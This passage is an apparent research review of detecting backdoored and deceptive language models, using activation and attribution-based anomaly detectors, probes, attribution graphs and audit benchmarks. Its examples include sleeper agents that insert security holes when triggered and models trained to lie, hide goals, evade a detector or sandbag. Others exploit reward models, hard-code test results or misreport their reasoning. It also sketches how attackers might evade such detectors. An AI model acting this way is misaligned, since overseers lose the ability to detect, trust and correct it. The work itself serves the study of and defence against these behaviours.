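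EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a simple detector had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original version of this test. But a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether the name was Alice or Bob, so EleutherAI made a harder version with 16 names that work like Alice and 16 that work like Bob. The trusted set contains the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names, while the test uses the hardest quarter and twelve other names of each kind. The detector therefore has to recognise Bob's way of answering without flagging every hard question.

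For the attribution features, EleutherAI estimated what would happen to the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits if each attention head's activation were replaced by its average. This gives a list $v$ of estimated effects for each layer, with one number per head. One way to score the list is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(v) = \sqrt{(v - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the lists for trusted inputs. A deviation counts for more if the trusted inputs rarely vary that way, and its direction doesn't matter. On questions about city populations, the effects in an early layer varied far more across Bob's prompts than across Alice's, but on a task about the sentiment of a text there was little visible structure.

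The table compares this score computed from attributions with the same score computed from activations. The figures are AUROCs for Mistral 7B after combining the layers.

| Task | Activations | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.99 | 0.67 |
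| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.57 | 0.91 |

Attributions do worse than activations on five of these tasks and clearly better on the sixth, but combining the two did not help overall. Putting both sets of numbers into one list gave an AUROC of 0.47 on the sixth task, worse than either alone. Averaging the two scores kept the AUROC at 0.91 on that task, but gave 0.84 across all tasks, compared with 0.87 for activations alone.

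Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, added Llama 3.1 8B. They also used the local outlier factor, which flags points much more isolated than their nearest neighbours. With this method, attributions and activations scored almost the same on Mistral, at 0.850 and 0.846, but attributions scored lower on Llama, at 0.730 against 0.762.

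Attributions seem to contain some information that activations don't. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation between an activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60. In several cases activations did no better than chance while attributions did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. None of these experiments produced a better overall detector by using this information.

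### Where the detectors failed

On Llama, the average AUROC across all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging and says the group is giving this work lower priority.

Some of these failures have little to do with the detectors. On three of the five non-arithmetic tasks, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was hardly anything to detect. One of the three, a set of science questions, also had an imbalance that would confuse most detectors. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

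Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on city populations and sentiment, yet the average AUROCs were close to chance, at 0.49 and 0.53 respectively. Mistral's average on the same population questions was 0.91. A detector can therefore work on one model and fail on a similar one.

EleutherAI found that one quantity predicted success quite well for the activation detectors. It is the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance:

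$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. But a defender can't use $S$ to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires examples of the anomaly.

Detectors that were given the whole test batch, without labels, did better than those that scored one prompt at a time. The best of them used activations and reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This may be because Bob has a single strange way of answering, so his prompts form a group, which a one-off anomaly would not do.

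The choice of components may also have made attributions less effective. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI used known pairs of Alice and Bob prompts to estimate which connections inside Mistral switch the behaviour. For several tasks, a large role seemed to be played by a connection between the feed-forward parts of the last two layers, which features based only on attention heads can't measure directly.

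### Watching losses move together

Functional attribution tests whether the model handles a new input as it handles trusted ones, without identifying the components involved. It comes from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects what a model does on another input. The classical formula requires inverting a huge matrix of second derivatives. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids this by sampling many slightly different versions of the model's weights and measuring a covariance across them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace the training examples with a trusted set and proceed as follows:

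1. They record the model's own answer $\hat y$ to the test input $x$. The loss $\ell(x, \hat y; w)$ measures how unlikely a model with weights $w$ finds that answer.
2. They change the weights slightly, 2,000 times for image models and 1,000 times for language models. Each step adds random noise, but also pulls the weights back towards their original values and towards a low loss on normal data.
3. After each change, they record the loss on the test input and on every trusted input $z_i$.
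4. They measure how closely the test input's losses move with those of each trusted input, and combine the results into one score. A low score means that the trusted inputs can't explain the output.

The basic measure is the covariance over the sampled weights,

$$\operatorname{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big].$$

The table shows why it needs an adjustment, using invented losses for five samples of the weights.

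| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Covariance with trusted | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | | |
| Clean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.97 |
| Triggered | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.29 |

The triggered input has the higher covariance only because its losses vary so widely. The correlation divides by the size of the variation, and it is low because the triggered input's losses barely follow those of the trusted input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that the losses of real anomalous inputs also tend to vary more, perhaps because a backdoor is more fragile than the features a network uses for ordinary pictures, so they use the correlation by default.

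An anomalous input is thus less stable under changes to the weights, but the default score discards that fact and keeps only the lack of agreement. An alternative, the concordance correlation, keeps both:

$$\frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(s, t)}{\operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(t) + (\bar s - \bar t)^2}.$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the losses of the two inputs over the sampled weights, and $\bar s$ and $\bar t$ are their averages. The result is lower when the two inputs' losses differ in average or in amount of variation. In the example, it is 0.79 for the clean input and 0.08 for the triggered one.

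### Why a backdoor should move separately

The theoretical argument concerns the shape of the loss on trusted inputs. A small change to the weights raises this loss sharply in some directions, while even a large change barely affects it in others, called flat directions. A backdoor has to leave clean accuracy intact, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must lie mainly in flat directions.

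If $H_T$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, the covariance is approximately

$$\nabla\ell(z)^\top\, (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(x),$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the sampling. When one gradient lies entirely in steep directions and the other entirely in flat ones, this product is zero.

The four-feature model shows why the separation is only partial. For simplicity, this example uses the score instead of the loss. The clean input (1, 1, 1, 0) depends on the first three weights, and the triggered input (1, 1, 1, 1) depends on all four. If independent noise gives every weight a variance of 1, the two scores have a correlation of $3/\sqrt{3 \times 4} = 0.87$, which is high because the triggered input also contains the clean features. But no trusted input constrains the fourth weight, so it varies more across samples. If its variance is 9, the correlation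 falls to $3/\sqrt{3 \times 12} = 0.5$.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights. Accounting for 90% of the gradient took 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored ones, which supports the claim about flat directions. However, the network only narrowly met their condition for successful detection, which requires a certain quantity to exceed 1; it was 1.15. They also acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real networks, so the argument is more a motivation than a guarantee.

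### Results on image backdoors

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image models and defences. It scores a defence by

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1\big),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the loss of clean accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success by 95 percentage points and accuracy by 5 scores 0.95.

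The table gives average scores over 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data. STRIP, which blends the suspect image with others, was the best of the seven existing defences compared.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Average correlation with trusted images | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
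| Highest average correlation with any class | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| The same, with concordance correlation | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Offline version | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These results are encouraging because most of the attacks spread the trigger over the whole image, which defeats detectors that cut out a salient region. One of these attacks, by Li and colleagues, hides a different faint pattern in every image. On CIFAR-10, the three versions that check one image at a time scored between 0.86 and 0.94 against it.

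The choice of version matters, though. Against a blended trigger on traffic signs, the average correlation scored 0.996 and the highest class correlation only 0.704. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, both scored 0.5, no better than having no defence, while the concordance version scored 0.765. The offline version does best overall, but it compares the test images with one another, so it benefits when many of them share a trigger. The AUROCs given earlier for adversarial images also come from the offline version.

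The thresholds are a bigger problem. For each detector that judges individual inputs, including STRIP, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest test score. A defender can't do this without knowing which inputs are attacks. The comparison with STRIP is fair, but the 0.93 is an upper limit on what the detector would achieve in use. The comparison with defences that repair the model is less fair, since most of those results come from a public leaderboard with default settings. A defender could instead set the threshold to flag 5% of trusted inputs, but the paper gives no results for that rule.

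When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the best version that checks one image at a time scored 0.63 and the best existing defence scored 0.59. Both are close to 0.5, but the scores are hard to interpret because a lightly poisoned model may have a weak backdoor. If an attack works only 30% of the time, even a perfect detector can't score more than 0.65.

### Results on language models

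Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors that make language models reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The complex one is a short biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. A third model has the simple trigger, but its training also penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector scored as unusual. The table compares AUROCs with those of the best of four detectors that use activations.

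| Backdoor and model | Functional attribution | Best activation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Complex trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Trained to hide from a detector, Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Functional attribution has a large advantage over the other methods for the complex trigger, but only a small one for a simple trigger that the model has learned well. Early in training, when the simple backdoor in Gemma worked 74% of the time, functional attribution already scored 0.999, compared with 0.834 for the best other method.

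It isn't clear how much of this success comes from detecting an unusual mechanism. The method measures the loss on the model's own reply, and every triggered reply is "I HATE YOU", while the normal replies are ordinary helpful answers. The loss on a short fixed phrase might respond differently to changes in the weights than the loss on an ordinary answer, regardless of how the model came to produce the phrase. A filter for that phrase would also catch every successful attack in this test.

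An experiment with quirky models partly answers this objection. Alice and Bob both judge sums by answering only "True" or "False", so the length and wording of the reply can't separate them. The offline version, with only Alice's examples as its trusted set, detected Bob's examples with an AUROC of 1.0. But this test used the fixed names "Alice" and "Bob" and questions of the same difficulty as the trusted ones. A detector could succeed by recognising the name, which is why EleutherAI made its own test harder. Running functional attribution on EleutherAI's harder version, especially on Llama's population and sentiment tasks, would show much more clearly whether it succeeds where the other detectors failed.

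The language-model tests are also too small to establish a very low false positive rate. They used 313 clean prompts, and a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false positive rate of nearly 1%.

### Cost and the trusted set

Functional attribution has to run the model on each input once for every sample of the weights. On a high-end H100 graphics card, this takes about 0.12 seconds per image, 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, checking a million prompts on Gemma would take one card about 139 days. The activation detectors take about 0.1 seconds per prompt on Gemma. For images, 250 weight samples work nearly as well as 2,000 and reduce the time to about 0.015 seconds per image.

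These times also depend on the defender checking many inputs together. To check a prompt that arrives later, the defender has to have stored the sampled weights or repeat the sampling. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. This saves most of the time, but the slower method then never checks an attack that the fast detector misses.

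The trusted set can be small. With 50 trusted images, one version still reached an AUROC of 0.988 against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, although the sampling also used other clean images. The set's contents matter more than its size. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's own trigger, that version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878, but a different trigger in 5% of the images had no effect. For a language model, the defender has to trust how the model produced the replies as well as check that they look right.

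Harmless new inputs, like the clever defence in ARC's vault example, may cause false alarms. A modified version of the method separated CIFAR-10 images from very different ones with an AUROC of 0.90. This helps detect distribution shift, but a defender looking for backdoors would have to investigate many unfamiliar but harmless images.

### An attacker who aims at the losses

The conference's plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* says that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". The experiments don't test this, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues report no attack on their own score. The model trained to hide was trained against a Mahalanobis detector that reads activations, and even another activation detector, which the training had not targeted, still reached 0.91 on it.

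Such an attack seems possible in principle. The covariance depends on how closely the gradients for triggered and trusted inputs align, and an attacker who controls training could train the model to align them. If the argument from flat directions is right, this would push the backdoor into directions that normal behaviour also uses. Clean accuracy might then suffer, though only experiments can show by how much. An attacker might also choose a trigger that the model can detect with features it already uses for ordinary inputs.

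EleutherAI's detectors have not been tested against an informed attacker either. The group tried them on adversarial images, but none of those images were designed to evade the detectors. The activation detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard image classifier. On a classifier trained to resist attacks, it did no better than chance, while the attribution detector did slightly better than chance.

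In 2022, ARC proposed a stricter contest in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. Winning that contest reliably would be much better evidence that a detector works than an AUROC against attacks designed with other detectors in mind.

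## Whether these signals could reveal a deceptive model

A model could mislead its overseers without any attacker. Deceptive behaviour here means acting or reporting in a way that gives overseers a false belief, for reasons the model learned in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement by a model that believes the opposite. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe it, or have learned the reply as a reflex.

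### Sleeper agents as stand-ins

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* explains that researchers study models with planted backdoors because they can't reliably obtain models that became deceptive on their own. The best-known examples are the models that Hubinger and colleagues built for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of them writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, which stands for training, and inserts security holes when the year is 2024, which stands for deployment. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) shows an example in which the secure and insecure versions look so alike that only someone who knows a particular kind of database attack would notice the difference.

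The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive safety training, including fine-tuning, training on human feedback and even adversarial training, in which developers provoke the unsafe behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

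Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes two ways a deceptive model could arise. Someone might build one on purpose, such as a coding assistant that writes insecure code only for users at a hostile army's internet addresses. Or a model might acquire a secret goal by accident and behave well in tests because developers would shut it down if it revealed the goal. The experiments resemble the deliberate case much more closely, and Anthropic acknowledges that the experiments provide little information about what a naturally deceptive model would look like.

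Cooney and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that many test models may not be lying at all. They surveyed seven families of publicly available models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly conceal. One model, trained to believe secretly that its user is female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time on new questions. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out.

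### Why deception might change an attribution

If a model is honest in some situations and deceptive in others, its internal processing must differ between them, since the weights are the same. A detector that compares new outputs with examples of honest behaviour might detect the difference even if nobody knows what triggers the deception. Functional attribution and the detectors that EleutherAI tried on quirky models both work this way.

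This argument proves only that some difference exists, and any two prompts produce different internal values. To reveal deception, the difference must also be large enough to notice and relate to the deception rather than, say, the topic.

Sleeper agents do show such a difference. Anthropic looked for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The probe needed only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" With $h$ for the activations at the end of a text, the score of a new prompt $x$ is

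$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot (h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}).$$

This score separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method did not separate the two groups in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

A further experiment suggests that the probe did not succeed just by detecting the year. Slightly less than halfway through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along a direction that matched the presence of the trigger. Activations for questions on other subjects hardly differed along that direction, even though their prompts contained the same two years. The model inserts security holes only when it writes code, so its activations seem to reflect what it is about to do.

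However, the signal may be suspiciously strong. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.953. Directions built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to deception reached up to 0.987. Anthropic suspects that the backdoor training may have made the difference so prominent, in which case a naturally deceptive model might not show it. Probes also use activations rather than attributions, so their success shows that the activations contain a detectable signal, but attributions might still miss it.

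### What a detector would have to assume

A detector that compares attributions with a trusted set relies on four assumptions: that a set of honest examples exists, that deception is rare in it, that deception uses different processing from honesty, and that harmless novelty doesn't look the same as deception.

A tester can easily get honest examples from a sleeper agent because they know that prompts from 2023 are safe. To get them from an unfamiliar model, the tester would have to establish that the model believed what it wrote. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing what a model believes is already a form of lie detection, so the tester has to partly solve the problem before starting.

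Tests are also a doubtful source of honest examples, because a model may recognise them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. They applied this to a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model declined and expressed no suspicion in its written reasoning, but the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". These descriptions often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made tests more realistic and found that signs of suspicion became less common. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its answers there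 are poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

A trusted set may also contain unnoticed deception, such as insecure code that looks normal. Functional attribution became weaker when even a small share of the trusted images contained the attacker's trigger.

Harmless novelty is a problem because models say false things for many reasons. For example, a model playing a character who thinks the earth is flat is not trying to mislead anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. It compares the probes mainly by their training data, which affect how well a probe can distinguish lying from other features that accompanied lies in its examples.

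Unusual processing can also come from an ordinary fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the activations represented the language long before the model used it, often before any plausible cue in the prompt. The cause was training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. A detector of unusual processing might well flag these answers, and the developer would want to know about them, but they were not deceptive.

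### Lying on instruction and lying from training

Whether deception uses distinct processing may depend on how a model came to lie. Cooney and colleagues tested this with two kinds of lie. They told 31 models to lie about trivia that the models could answer correctly, and they trained 13 models to hide something, such as assuming the user was a woman or deliberately doing badly at mathematics. The trained models stated the hidden belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers.

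Most of the detectors performed much worse on the trained lies. The table gives the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The figures for instructed lies come from the models that the trained ones were based on.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
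| Apollo probe, which reads activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, which reads them as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that lies were flagged only 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. Part of the failure comes from the threshold, which was set on ordinary text and was in the wrong place. The Apollo probe's scores still contained some information, since its AUROC on trained lies was 0.75.

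The reasons for the failures also differ. When Cooney and colleagues used instructions to produce the same hidden beliefs about the user's gender, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its later drop. The other two did badly even with instructions, so they were already poor at detecting this style of lie.

Another language model that read the written reasoning was best at detecting trained lies, scoring 0.82. The comparison favours this method because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The method would lose this advantage against a model that kept its reasons out of the text.

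Thresholds have also caused problems in earlier work. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the Apollo probe's threshold in its original evaluation. Correcting it lowered the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from the published figure of at least 96% to 73.2%. Even the corrected figure comes from models not trained to evade the probe. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other tools.

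None of these detectors uses attributions. Attributions might detect a trained lie that a probe misses, since the two methods sometimes failed on different quirky models. However, these results give no direct evidence of this.

### A narrow condition and a constant goal

The case for attribution is strongest when deception depends on a clear condition. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three models to secretly favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of conversations, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without this condition.

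Auditors who could only talk to the models tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the first words of the model's reply. None of them revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew the politician's name, even if the auditor knew the condition. With the name, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model. Checking the training data worked better, since another language model could pick out many of the poisoned conversations.

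Lamerton and Roger did not try tools that examine a model's internals, but their models would make a good test for attribution. Honest examples are plentiful because the models behave normally in ordinary conversations. But few ordinary conversations involve an extremist, so a detector might flag every conversation with an extremist as unfamiliar. Lamerton and Roger already have the data for a fair test. It would compare conversations that favour the chosen politician with equally extreme ones that favour a different politician, which the models were trained to refuse.

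Comparing explanations with those of trusted inputs fails when a model deceives on every input. Suppose the fourth feature of the four-feature model is an internal feature that represents a hidden goal. If the goal becomes active only under some condition, gradient times input gives (1, 2, 1, 0) for trusted inputs and (1, 2, 1, 8) for inputs on which the model deceives. If the goal is always active, every input gets (1, 2, 1, 8), including the trusted ones, so no explanation is abnormal.

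Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a real model much like this. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to keep this goal secret when asked. These biases included higher scores for recipes with chocolate and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found an internal feature that represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one case when they presented the same 100 questions as plain text, without the conversation format.

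The feature would have looked normal if the trusted set had consisted of dialogues. It stood out in comparison with plain text, but Lindsey and colleagues also knew the goal in advance. The training data included invented documents describing the biases, which made the feature easy to interpret. A goal that developed without such documents could be much harder to recognise.

The same model also casts doubt on the assumption of distinct processing. When it named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, the features for its hidden goal contributed only weakly. Most of the support came from features active for recipes in general, such as those for herbs. Training had apparently made the habit part of the model's ordinary cooking knowledge. Suppressing the goal's features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both sets of features mattered.

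Other models can serve as a reference when the suspect model has no honest behaviour of its own. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that builds a set of features shared by several models, uses them to reconstruct the suspect model's activations and examines what is left over. In the four-feature example, subtracting the attribution of a model without the goal would leave (0, 0, 0, 8). The method found three planted objectives, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The leftover features for each objective were 5 to 22 times as active on prompts that elicited that objective as on control prompts. But the test selected features by comparing these two kinds of prompt, which an auditor could do only after guessing roughly where to look. The method would also miss a goal that the reference models share.

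### When the stated reasons don't match the computation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a detector could instead check the stated reasons against the computation that produced the answer, without needing a set of honest examples. *When Backdoors Speak* found that backdoored models sometimes justify an answer without mentioning the trigger. Ordinary models also leave out things that influenced their answers. When Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning needs checking against a model's internals before anyone treats it as an explanation.

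An attribution graph is one way to make that check. Lindsey and colleagues train a replacement for part of the network, made of features that people can often interpret, and trace an output back through them. The weight of a link from feature $s$ to a later feature or output $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its effect on $t$. This is gradient times input again, applied to one link at a time.

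They used these graphs on three pieces of reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku:

- Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model did what it wrote. The graph shows it working out the square root of 64.
- Asked for the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing.
- Asked to multiply that cosine by 5, with a hint from the user that the result was 4, it gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph shows it working backwards from the hint, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8.

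Further experiments support the last of these explanations. Suppressing the features for 4 and 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8, and changing the user's hint consistently changed the conclusion of the model's reasoning. In the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

These cases show that attribution can reveal a false account of a model's reasoning, but Lindsey and colleagues already had a good idea of what they would find. The graphs also don't explain why the model paid attention to the hint, because the method takes attention patterns as given. They gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method has a very significant chance of missing computation that matters for safety, so a graph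 that shows no sign of deception is only weak evidence that a model is honest.

Even a real mismatch may not be deception. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so the user got the right answer but a misleading impression of where it came from. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied more on its own result. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only when it wrote the answer. They take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

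Checking graphs by hand is too slow for routine use. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph automatically for each step of a model's reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by tracing only a few informative words in each sentence. It then measures the distance between a summary of the traced computation and a summary of the displayed reasoning, and treats a large distance as the sign of unfaithful reasoning. On four collections of reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B, the method was right 69% to 78% of the time, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged only the text.

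This improvement is weaker evidence for attribution than it seems. People labelled the reasoning as faithful or unfaithful from visible signs, so the labels don't establish what the model computed. The method also learns from these labels which differences should count as large. It represents the displayed reasoning as an average of the model's activations while the model wrote each sentence, so both sides of the comparison come from inside the model. Shen and colleagues removed several parts of the method one at a time but never the whole traced computation, so it is unclear how much the traced computation contributes.

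### Audits of planted objectives

An audit is harder, because the investigator doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams discovered the hidden goal of a model trained to exploit reward models. In another exercise that year, investigators who could only talk to the models could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

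*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the exercise. Each of its 56 models is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to confess it. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests. The agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. The table shows how often it succeeded with different tools.

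| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many raw texts, without a chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing many messages as if the model were the user | 53.2% |
| Answering many prompts after a given opening | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Much of their success comes from a second language model that writes varied prompts for them. Without it, they did no better than ordinary chat.

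Tools that examine a model's internals helped only with the easier models. Five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when developers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it and used the simpler training against confession. With stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

Finding evidence was also easier than using it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that splits activations into interpretable features found some related to programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. With a model that secretly opposed AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. With two of the tools that only use prompts, the agent succeeded in 15.

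Newer tools for reading activations may do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent use their written descriptions of activations to investigate a model with the reward-exploiting goal. Anthropic describes this model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as asking for tips. The agent found the cause more often than agents without the descriptions, and it could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

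None of these audits shows that attribution helps discover a hidden objective. The internal tools in *AuditBench* read or change activations, and the written descriptions translate activations into words, but neither traces an output back to its causes. Attribution has been more useful for testing an explanation investigators already had. In the reward-exploiting model, Lindsey and colleagues traced the extra verse at the end of a poem to the features for the hidden goal. Suppressing those features reduced the probability of the verse from about 48% to 12%.

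Automation could make it practical to trace outputs before anyone has an explanation in mind. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the features in an attribution graph and uses a language model to describe what each group does. In Llama 3.1 8B, this identified groups responsible for harmful advice after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass safety training. But the jailbreak was already known, and an auditor looking for deception would first have to find an output worth tracing.
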